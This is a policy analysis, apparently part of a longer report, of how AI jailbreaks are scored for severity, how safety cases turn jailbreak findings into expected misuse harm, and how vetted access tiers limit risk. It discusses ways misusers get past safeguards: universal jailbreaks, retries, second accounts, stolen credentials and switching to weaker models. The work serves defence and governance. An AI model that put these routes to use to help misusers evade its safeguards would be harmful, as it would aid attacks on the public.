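Adding scores also lets a high score on one axis make up for a low score on another. Suppose, for illustration, that all four axes run from 0 to 4. One jailbreak gives experts very dangerous help with a few tasks, is hard to use, and is known only to a trusted researcher. It scores 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. Another gives slight help with a few tasks but is fairly easy to use and find. It scores 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6. Both start at the same level, though the first could become far worse if it leaked.

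The scores are added, with two exceptions. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or public it is. Reviewers may also raise the level given by the total, but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, because a single output is dangerous enough on its own, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open one.

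The floor prevents a provider from scoring a jailbreak as high and then lowering the rating to medium, but the provider still uses its own judgement to choose the four scores that set the floor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that companies already contest the severity of what outsiders report to them. A published scale would at least help researchers and companies see where they disagree. If a researcher scores breadth at 3 and the company scores it at 1, they can test the jailbreak on more tasks.

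### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in logging software that a huge number of programs used. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on what other tools and models can already do. If somebody had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and got it to discover Log4Shell when no other tool or model could, the gain would have been large. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today is rated CJS-0, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero.

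The 2021 case also shows why reviewers need to be able to raise a level. If the jailbreak had worked only on Log4Shell, its breadth would have been 0, which would have lowered the total for a discovery that threatened much of the internet. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level, a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, fits this case.

A jailbreak can therefore fall from a high severity level to zero without anyone fixing it. The rule against lowering a level applies within a single assessment, so a provider that reassesses the jailbreak a year later can presumably rate it lower because the baseline has moved.

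By the same reasoning, Amazon's technique would probably get CJS-0, the lowest rating, because weaker models could do everything in the report. That is a little convenient for Anthropic, since the scale is its own and the jailbreak had just cost it 19 days of sales. But CNAS had proposed a similar criterion four days before Anthropic first outlined its own, and the idea is sound, because taking a model away from attackers achieves little if they can get the same help elsewhere.

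### A baseline that rivals can move

The drawback is that the severity of a jailbreak of one company's model depends on what other companies have released. If a rival releases a model that finds difficult vulnerabilities for anyone who asks, jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to do the same immediately become less severe.

It's unclear whether the baseline should include what people can get by jailbreaking the rival's model. One reason to include it is that an attacker can use help from a poorly defended model just as well as help from a permissive one. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 for an average of $58 each, and the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". But a cheap jailbreak of a less capable model raises the baseline only to the level of that model's abilities.

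But if jailbroken models count as existing tools, and one prompt jailbreaks every leading model on the same day, each company could cite the others' jailbroken models and report a capability gain of zero, even though attackers had gained a great deal. Such a prompt is plausible, since Barton-Cooper's worked unchanged on three out of four models. In June, Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models that needed no bypass, which avoids this problem, but the draft's definition of capability gain doesn't require that comparison.

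Small gains can also add up unnoticed. If five successive releases, from any company, each give attackers 20% more capability than the best tool before it, each jailbreak brings only a modest gain, but after the fifth, attackers have about 2.5 times the capability they started with. A moving baseline is the right one for deciding whether to suspend a particular model, but somebody also has to keep a fixed baseline to judge how dangerous AI misuse is becoming overall.

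### What rating software flaws can teach

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, looks for lessons in two decades of scoring software vulnerabilities. The best-known system is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Log4Shell got a 10, and its base score hasn't changed because CVSS rates the flaw itself, not how much an attacker gains from it compared with other tools.

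Security teams learned that a severity score isn't enough to decide what to fix first, since attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws. Two other systems help them prioritize. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that ends in an action, such as fixing the flaw at once or waiting for the next scheduled update.

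Anthropic's draft combines severity with something like likelihood, because its last two axes describe how quickly a jailbreak could become a real-world problem. A single level is convenient when someone needs a quick answer, but it hides whether a jailbreak is dangerous, widespread or a bit of both. Publishing all four scores alongside the level would solve this. The draft has very little that corresponds to SSVC. Anthropic promises immediate measures only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, and leaves the response to the other levels open.

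Software flaws are also easier to score than jailbreaks. Anyone with a copy of the affected version can reproduce the flaw, apply the published formula and challenge the vendor's score years later. A jailbreak works on a hosted system that the provider may change at any time, and it may succeed on only one attempt in ten. Scoring capability gain also requires running the same tasks on other models and tools, which is much more work than applying a formula.

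An equivalent of EPSS for jailbreaks would be even harder to build. EPSS is trained on records of attacks on many organisations' networks, but only the provider can see how often people use a jailbreak on its model. Providers would have to pool their data, perhaps under the March 2025 agreement described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*.

### Where the other schemes differ

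On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, CNAS proposed its own four axes for rating jailbreak severity. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, followed in November with a scheme modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) lists three criteria for the scheme.

| What the criterion measures | Anthropic's draft, July | CNAS, June | Frontier Model Forum, November |
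|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gains |
| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth | Universality | Scope |
| How easily it becomes an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis | Ease of deployment |
| How long a task it works for | No separate axis | Depth | Not in Ferreira's list |
| Who can get hold of it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Not in Ferreira's list |

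Anthropic and CNAS differ most on depth. CNAS distinguishes between jailbreaks that work for a single question, a longer conversation, and a long task that the model carries out with its tools. This distinction would have helped describe the UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5, which the institute developed for single questions within hours and extended at least partly to agentic work within days. On Anthropic's scale, that progress would presumably appear as greater breadth or easier weaponization, and readers couldn't tell from the scores what had changed.

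CNAS also gives its highest universality rating to jailbreaks that work across several domains. On Anthropic's scale, a prompt that unlocked both cyberattacks and biological weapons would score no higher for breadth than one that unlocked only the same range of cyberattacks. But CNAS doesn't explain how to combine its four axes, so two officials could agree on all four ratings and still disagree about how severe the jailbreak was.

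The Forum's first two criteria closely match Anthropic's, and its third resembles ease of weaponization. Of Anthropic's axes, only discoverability has no obvious counterpart. The Forum may have dropped it, treated it as part of ease of deployment, or kept it in a smaller role.

There are good arguments for dropping discoverability from the rating. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 for discoverability, then gets the maximum score the day somebody posts it. The rating therefore depends partly on whether people keep the jailbreak secret, and partly on the assumption that nobody else will find it. Still, a provider deciding which of two jailbreaks to fix first needs to know which one is already on social media.

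An older score, from the jailbreak buyer 0DIN, leaves out the comparison with existing tools. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 based on how many models and companies they affect, how many subjects they work on and how dangerous their outputs are. A jailbreak that works on every company's model gets a higher score from 0DIN, but might be rated less severe under Anthropic's draft, for the reason described above. The 0DIN score suits a buyer ranking jailbreaks by how widely they work, but is less useful for judging whether a government should worry.

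If the Forum's members adopt its scheme, a "high" rating from Google should mean roughly the same as one from OpenAI. But the rules would still come from an industry body, and unless outsiders can check the ratings, companies would still be judging their own models.

### A standing process for the US government

CNAS proposes that the government do much of the assessment itself. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would run a permanent process for jailbreak incidents. They would receive each report, reproduce the jailbreak and variants of it, try it on other companies' models, rate its severity, inform the rest of the government and decide what to make public. They would also meet providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

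Testing other models would have been the most valuable step in June, because the dispute depended on whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. On the day of the order, Anthropic said it had found other public models that could do the same work. Government testers could have checked that claim over a weekend, and officials would not have had to rely on Amazon's report or Anthropic's reply.

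CNAS also wants the response to match the severity of the jailbreak. The mildest option is to patch the jailbreak. Stronger options are to change the safeguards more broadly or to limit access to people with a verified identity, and the most drastic is to withdraw the model from the public. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. In June, the government went almost directly to withdrawal.

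Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In the meantime, it has voluntarily committed to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also notify the government of significant jailbreaks, let officials test the fixes independently, and provide computing power for government research. Finally, it will take part in a clearing house for software vulnerabilities that an executive order created on 2 June, a week before Fable 5's launch.

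These commitments should make another surprise less likely, but they let Anthropic decide which jailbreaks are significant enough to report. They also apply only to Anthropic. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that did not prevent the dispute, so early access does not replace agreed rules for handling jailbreaks found later.

The government's own standards may be hard for outsiders to examine. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier models' capabilities but was not releasing it publicly. Secrecy can be sensible for test questions, but it makes less sense for the rule that decides when a company has to withdraw a product, because companies can't prepare for a threshold they don't know. Both Anthropic's draft and CNAS's proposal leave open how severe a jailbreak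 has to be before the government should take a model away from its customers.

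## From jailbreaks to expected harm

A severity rating describes one jailbreak. To decide whether a model is safe enough to sell, a provider also has to estimate how much harm people will do with all the jailbreaks they find, including those nobody reports.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to link jailbreaks to expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this example, an imaginary developer claims that the expected harm from misuse of its model will stay below a limit, T, measured for example in deaths or dollars a year. The developer accepts that people will find jailbreaks, but argues that its safeguards make misuse so slow that most misusers give up, and that it can respond to a new jailbreak before the risk passes T.

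### From testers' hours to misusers who give up

First, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that a misuser would realistically need to make. Testers then try to get the model to answer them, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent getting past the safeguards.

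Real bans would interrupt the testers, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their hours. To set the size of the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks.

The testers have to be better than the misusers at finding jailbreaks, and they have to try hard. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying testers bonuses for success and excluding anyone who owns shares in the company, because shareholders would have a reason not to find a jailbreak that delays a launch.

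The misusers in the model are novices, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Experts estimate how many attempts people make in a year, how long they keep going, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. The safeguards then enter the calculation as a delay:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests, Q is how many a misuser would make per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) is the extra time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. After r requests, the misuser has the same chance of success as with an unprotected model, but gets there E(r) days later. The expected harm per year is:

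R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

In this formula, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t days, and f(t) describes how many days misusers are willing to spend. The model's uplift is R with the model on sale minus R without it.

As a simplified example, suppose a project requires 60 harmful requests. At two requests a day, it takes 30 days with an unprotected model. It takes 120 days without a model, and everyone who finishes succeeds. Suppose the share of misusers who keep going for at least t days is exp(−t/40), so they last 40 days on average.

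| Situation | Days needed | Misusers who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 120 | 5% |
| Safeguards that cost one extra day per request | 90 | 11% |
| Misuser finds a universal jailbreak in 10 days | 40 | 37% |
| Misuser copies a universal jailbreak | 30 | 47% |
| No safeguards | 30 | 47% |

Working safeguards remove most of the uplift even though they don't permanently block any single request. A universal jailbreak restores most of that uplift because the misuser has to find a jailbreak only once instead of 60 times.

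### The race after release

Testing before release isn't enough to bound the risk, because customers will probe the model for far longer than the testers did. The imaginary developer therefore keeps testing after release. Its testers watch social media and forums for new jailbreaks, and can buy them on black markets with as much money as a novice would have. If the updated estimate shows that the risk is on track to exceed T, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

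Clymer and colleagues used a simulation to check whether responding within a month is soon enough. Misuse attempts start at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working completely. Misusers who are partway through keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone with an unprotected model. Averaged over many runs, the risk passes T three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer that responds within one month would have two months to spare.

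The three-month figure comes from example inputs, so it doesn't describe any real model. But a delay is plausible wherever misuse takes a long time, because a jailbreak that appears today can't cause a disaster until somebody has finished the work. The argument fails for harm that takes only days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case to future research.

The developer can stop misusers in time if noticing a jailbreak and responding to it together take less time than the misusers need. Noticing can easily take longer than responding. The secret jailbreak in the earlier example worked for 92 days, which would use up all three months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, says that the company had given less priority to offline monitoring of its biology safeguards because the results weren't useful enough to act on. The company relied more on its bug bounty and on contractors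 who search the dark web for jailbreaks. The report also says that the jailbreaks the company learned of privately took longer to fix than it had hoped.

Two of the assumptions may make fixing a jailbreak in time look easier than it is. The first is that a new jailbreak doesn't lead to more attempts at misuse, though a famous one might. The second is that misusers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from making more. If the second is wrong, a misuser could collect months' worth of answers in an afternoon, and a fix the next morning would come too late.

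Anthropic similarly assumes that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If public universal jailbreaks were available on 10–20% of days, the most it forecast in 2025, a misuser who needed help on 40 separate days would take 200 to 400 days to get it. A misuser who could get a complete plan in a single session would need only one day when a jailbreak was available. Anthropic thinks long projects benefit far more from continuing help, but says it can't be confident about this.

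### Tasks with many steps

A jailbreak that usually works can still fail somewhere in a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps, the jailbreak works 75% of the time on each, and every try is independent. The chance that all ten steps work the first time is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. If the misuser gets three tries per step, the chance of completing a step rises to 1 − 0.25³, or 98.4%, and the chance of completing all ten is about 85%.

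The provider can limit retries directly or close an account after a certain number of failures:

| Rule | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| One try per step | 5.6% |
| Two tries per step | 52% |
| Three tries per step | 85% |
| Unlimited tries, but a ban at the third failure overall | 39% |
| The same ban, but the misuser has a second account | 85% |

Banning a user at the third failure more than halves the chance of success compared with allowing three tries per step, but a second account cancels the whole benefit. The effectiveness of bans therefore depends on how well the provider stops people from opening new accounts. It also depends on the provider recognising the failures. A strict limit would soon ban honest customers whose work often triggers the classifiers.

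These figures are only illustrative, because real steps aren't independent. Retries help most when failures are due to chance. If the jailbreak fails on a quarter of requests because the classifier always blocks them, retrying won't help, and the misuser has to reword the request, find another jailbreak or get that step from another source.

The example also assumes that the misuser can tell when a step has failed. A refusal is obvious, but a wrong answer from a jailbroken model may look like a correct one.

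### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

It's hard to test whether a jailbreak makes harmful answers less accurate, since few people can grade instructions for a weapon. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in maths and biology. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost:

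tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, measured only on the questions it answers. If a model normally gets 90% of questions right but only 60% when jailbroken, the tax is a third.

"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight kinds of jailbreak on several Llama models and Claude 3.5 Haiku. All of them got past the refusals of models trained to decline maths questions, but the tax, meaning the proportion of the model's accuracy lost under the jailbreak, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. It was highest for attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt. Someone using one of those attacks to misuse a model would have got many answers, but most would have been wrong.

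This no longer offers providers much comfort, because stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from bug bounties and professional red teams, on five Claude models. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the text of a request, and stronger models can read the disguised text more easily. On every benchmark, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

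Attackers can also choose the strongest jailbreak instead of an average one. The strongest, an automated attack from Davies's team, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. In a test with 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past Anthropic's classifier 92–100% of the time, depending on the model. Making the attack better at evading the classifier didn't make the answers worse.

Some of the tax remains on harder work. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that required the least. In an early test on a tool-use task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%. Small losses also add up over a long task. If a model normally gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right 35% of the time. A tax of 2% lowers that to 28%, 7.7% lowers it to 16%, and 33.1% lowers it to less than 1%. These figures assume that nobody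 notices and corrects the mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, recommend that safety cases for frontier models not count on jailbreaks making answers much worse. However, they tested only Claude models on harmless benchmarks, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer beat Anthropic's classifiers. Three months earlier, Anthropic's risk report had counted on this drop in quality to some extent. It said, based on limited testing, that most known jailbreaks seemed to make the model less capable, "sometimes substantially". The most capable model it covered was Opus 4.6, which lost the least performance when jailbroken in the later study.

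### Guessed inputs and rare disasters

The hours testers spend looking for jailbreaks are the best-measured input to a safety case. Nobody knows how many people try to make a biological weapon each year, how long they keep trying or how often they would succeed. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think an uncertain model is usually better than none.

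Multiplying guesses makes the uncertainty grow quickly. If four inputs could each be three times too low, the result could be 81 times too low. A cautious developer that used the high end of every range would often get an estimate far above the truth. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations like this would "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

Experiments can narrow the estimates of some inputs. Anthropic gave people two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. But every plan contained critical failures. It takes judgement to estimate from those scores how likely a months-long project is to succeed in a real laboratory.

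The damage, D, is an even bigger problem because a few extreme cases can dominate the average. Suppose 99% of successful attacks cause $100 million of damage and 1% cause $1 trillion. The average is then about $10 billion, and nearly all of it comes from the rare case. After 50 successful attacks, there is still a 61% chance that none was extreme, in which case an average calculated from those attacks would be about 100 times too low.

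A limit on expected harm also treats a one-in-1,000 chance of ten million deaths as equal to 10,000 certain deaths. Many people would consider the first much worse, because a society can recover from the second more easily. A provider could therefore set a second limit, on the probability of any very large disaster.

### Attackers outside the model

A bound on harm from novices doesn't cover a state laboratory or a team of experts. Anthropic's February report separately assesses the risk of better-resourced teams developing new weapons, and its argument there relies mostly on what the model can't do. The classifiers don't target all the ways such a team might use the model, partly because blocking those uses would also block a great deal of useful biology. Anthropic rated this risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

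The argument also depends on the safeguards being switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

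The classifiers had therefore been off for this group for about nine months when Anthropic published its February report. The company was regularly sending the same test prompts to its own service and two cloud platforms to check that the classifiers blocked the same content everywhere, but these checks evidently didn't reveal the gap. None of the contractors needed a jailbreak, so even a perfect estimate of how hard the classifiers were to get past would not have measured this risk.

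The argument works less well for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Clymer and colleagues say that a safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, or when there are so many routes to harm that no set of test requests can represent them all. Both can be true in cybersecurity. A skilled intruder may need only one good exploit, so a narrow jailbreak that Anthropic would consider tolerable in biology might be enough.

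### Switching to the weakest model

A misuser who can't get past one company's safeguards can try another's, so if two models are equally capable, only the one that's easier to jailbreak determines the risk. In the earlier 60-request example, suppose misusers can finish in 40 days using a rival's model. Then 37% succeed, whether a better-protected model would have taken them 90 days or 900.

Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists could "shop around" in this way, and the gap they found between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 suggests that this could save a lot of effort. Known misuse also mostly involves weaker models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes notable cases that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. They involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and apart from one case of distillation, none involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Anthropic described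 the safeguards on its older models as less stringent, because those models could do less, according to a report carried by the Florida radio station WDBO. These cases are consistent with misusers choosing easier targets, but Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months of that period, and Anthropic's report can include only misuse that the company noticed.

As with severity ratings, each provider can point to its rivals' models and say that its own add almost no risk. Anthropic's reports therefore estimate both marginal risk, which is what its models add to the risk from other companies' models, and absolute risk, which is what the world would face if every developer had models and safeguards like Anthropic's. A provider with weak safeguards can have a low marginal risk because a rival's are weaker, but this doesn't lower its absolute risk.

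### How providers argue that the risk is acceptable

Clymer and colleagues' developer has a numerical limit. The real companies mostly state theirs in words.

If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says its developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic already treats several models, including Mythos 5.1, as having this ability. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, so the argument that it is safe to sell depends on its safeguards.

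In February Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It argued, as the safety case does, that a misuser needs months of help, that highly effective universal jailbreaks are rare, and that Anthropic can fix them. It knew of no public universal jailbreak of its strongest classifiers since May 2025. But it didn't publish a model that turns these points into expected harm, so readers can't test whether the rating would hold if an input changed.

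Anthropic's August report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threat models, although a cyber jailbreak had taken Fable 5 off the market two months earlier. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi accepts that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify, but still finds the omission odd. I agree, because Anthropic's public case is weakest on cyberattacks, where jailbreaks of its models have caused the most trouble.

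OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards once a model's capabilities reach its "High" level. It can also delay a release when it is unsure of the level. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. A delay protects the public until the model is released, but after that outsiders again have to trust OpenAI's judgement of which safeguards are sufficient.

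The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest in form to the work of Clymer and colleagues. It requires a safety case before the general release of any model that has reached a critical capability level, and a governance body within the company decides whether the case is adequate.

All three companies therefore decide for themselves whether their argument is good enough. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's risk reports as valuable for transparency but still largely reliant on self-reporting. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, may request an outside review of a risk report, but according to thezvi, it did not request one for the August report.

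## Choosing who gets access to which model

A provider unsure how well its safeguards will withstand attacks can limit who can use the model. As of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both sell their strongest models in several access tiers, from a public version that anyone can pay for to versions with fewer safeguards for vetted customers. They also don't release some of their models.

### The tiers in December 2026

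Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations in April, through Project Glasswing, a programme for companies and nonprofits that maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Fable 5 went on public sale a week after the announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* notes that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

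Other security teams can apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The program has had three tiers since October and now includes Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can join | Main conditions | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Any paying customer | None beyond the usual terms | Full safeguards |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, secure login | No default cap on users |
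| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Proof of security work, background checks on staff | 75 users per organisation |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review together with the US government | 25 users per organisation |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity check; individuals also need a physical security key | Full safeguards remain on GPT-6.2 Astra |
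| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Case-by-case approval | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand is delaying Red Team answers. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI runs similar checks on individuals, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI had already introduced a lighter check for ordinary business customers. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* describes a rule requiring organisations to verify their identity before using the newest models.

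No tier removes every safeguard. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in all three of its tiers, and warns approved users that the classifiers will still block some permitted work. OpenAI leaves Daybreak's reduced refusals off by default, so an approved user has to switch them on before making a request.

Both companies have separate programmes for biology. Anthropic's, described in *Made with Fable 5.1*, gives life scientists Mythos 5.1 with some safeguards adapted to professional research, while the others stay on. In *Trusted access for biology research*, OpenAI asks for a verifiable identity and employer, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission.

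Some customers receive a model's work without being able to prompt the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when a user can prompt the model directly, and much less likely when the user receives only a finished product such as a patch. Since August, business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their own code and suggest fixes, but they can't ask it for an exploit. Security firms can also apply to use the vetted models on behalf of clients. Under the managed-service option, the firm's staff review the work and the client never sees the raw output.

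A provider can also give a model to a small group first and widen access later. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a "small group of trusted partners" because the US government had asked it to delay the wider release. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that OpenAI describes the preview as a short-term step and objects to making this kind of government process the long-term default.

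### Expected jailbreaks in a public and a vetted tier

Suppose users find one universal jailbreak per 25,000 probing hours. The product rH then gives the expected number in each tier:

| | Public tier | Vetted tier |
|---|---|---|
| Probing hours a year | 50,000 | 500 |
| Expected finds | 2 | 0.02 |
| Chance of at least one | 86% | 2% |

By this measure, the vetted tier is a hundred times safer. This overstates the difference a little, because the vetted users are security professionals. If they find jailbreaks ten times as fast as the public, the expected number rises to 0.2 and the chance of at least one rises to 18%.

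A bigger problem is that vetted users don't need a jailbreak for anything their version already allows. A penetration tester with Red Team Access can ask for an exploit and get one, and so can anyone who steals the tester's login. A stolen public-tier account gives a thief little that a paid subscription wouldn't. If 200 organisations have 25 approved users each, and criminals take over one account in 1,000 each year, they would steal five accounts a year, which is 250 times the expected number of jailbreaks.

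A stolen account does less damage than a published jailbreak in one respect, since only one thief or a small group uses it and the provider can close it immediately. But the provider may not notice the theft, because requests for exploits are normal for that account. For the same reason, it may not notice when an employee misuses legitimate access or when a front company gets through the vetting.

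Many of the entry conditions are meant to reduce these risks. Organisations in the Anthropic programme must replace their API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon expires. From 15 December, even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Background checks should screen out some dishonest staff. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic also described paying outside firms to search forums and black markets for leaked credentials.

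Vetting can still fail. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, removed the affected individuals from Daybreak Blue and asked them to reapply. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that such checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

The weakest part of the Anthropic programme is its exception to data retention. Members normally have to let the company store their traffic, but organisations already exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos models can use the vetted versions internally without it. Some of the customers with the fewest safeguards may therefore leave no records for Anthropic to review, at least until its system for storing records in the customer's own cloud is ready.

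### What each lever does to expected harm

Limiting access is one of several ways to reduce the harm from jailbreaks. To compare them, suppose users find two jailbreaks a year, each works for 30 days, and ten misusers learn of each one and use it every day. That makes 2 × 30 × 10, or 600 misuser-days a year. The effects in this table are invented to show how each lever works:

| Change | Jailbreaks a year | Days each works | Misusers | Misuser-days |
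|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 30 | 10 | 600 |
| Half as many customers | 1 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Identity checks that turn away six of the ten misusers and a fifth of the probing | 1.6 | 30 | 4 | 192 |
| Safeguards that take twice as long to get past | 1 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Fixes that come twice as fast | 2 | 15 | 10 | 300 |
| Removal of one dangerous ability, the only one that four of the misusers wanted | 2 | 30 | 6 | 360 |

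Halving the number of customers reduces risk the most because fewer people look for jailbreaks and fewer misusers have an account on which to use the ones that others find. That assumes the provider drops customers at random, but a determined misuser will try harder than most to get back in. The advantage is also smaller for secret jailbreaks, which only the finder uses. Halving the number of customers also means that half of the honest ones lose access to the model.

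Identity checks do almost as well in this example and block far fewer honest customers. They also make bans more effective, because a misuser who loses an account can't easily open another. Their value depends on how hard it is to buy a verified account. A check at sign-up isn't enough if misusers can buy access from resellers, as Trim claimed to have done.

Stronger safeguards and faster fixes have the same effect in theory, but stronger safeguards usually cause more false alarms, while a faster fix barely inconveniences customers. However, a provider can't speed up the fix for a jailbreak it doesn't know about, and secret jailbreaks may account for most of the time that any are open. The two effects multiply, so doing both would leave 150 misuser-days, the same as halving the number of customers.

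Removing an ability from a model limits what even a universal jailbreak can unlock, but providers often only block the ability. Fable 5.1 refuses to write exploits, but it has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, the vetted version, so a good enough jailbreak could recover everything Mythos does. OpenAI instead offers GPT-6 Cyber as a separate model, so someone who jailbreaks the public GPT-6.2 Astra gets only what Astra can do. This is an advantage of separate models if the public one is clearly weaker at the dangerous task.

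All of these effects are limited, because once a rival's model offers the same help with less trouble, further restrictions on one provider's customers mostly send misusers to the rival.

### Staged release with a stopping rule

A staged release protects against a badly wrong estimate. Suppose a provider believes that users will find one jailbreak per 25,000 hours, but the true rate is one per 2,500. If it releases the model to everyone, users will find 20 jailbreaks in 50,000 hours of probing.

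Instead, the provider could first release the model to a group that will probe for about 5,000 hours, and promise to hold back the wider release if a universal jailbreak turns up. At the true rate, that group makes two finds on average and has an 86% chance of making at least one, which stops the release. Otherwise the release goes ahead and produces another 18. The expected total before the provider steps in is:

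2 + 0.135 × 18 ≈ 4.4

That is less than a quarter of the 20. The rule has a modest downside. Even if the model is as safe as the provider originally estimated, there is an 18% chance that the first group finds a jailbreak and delays the model.

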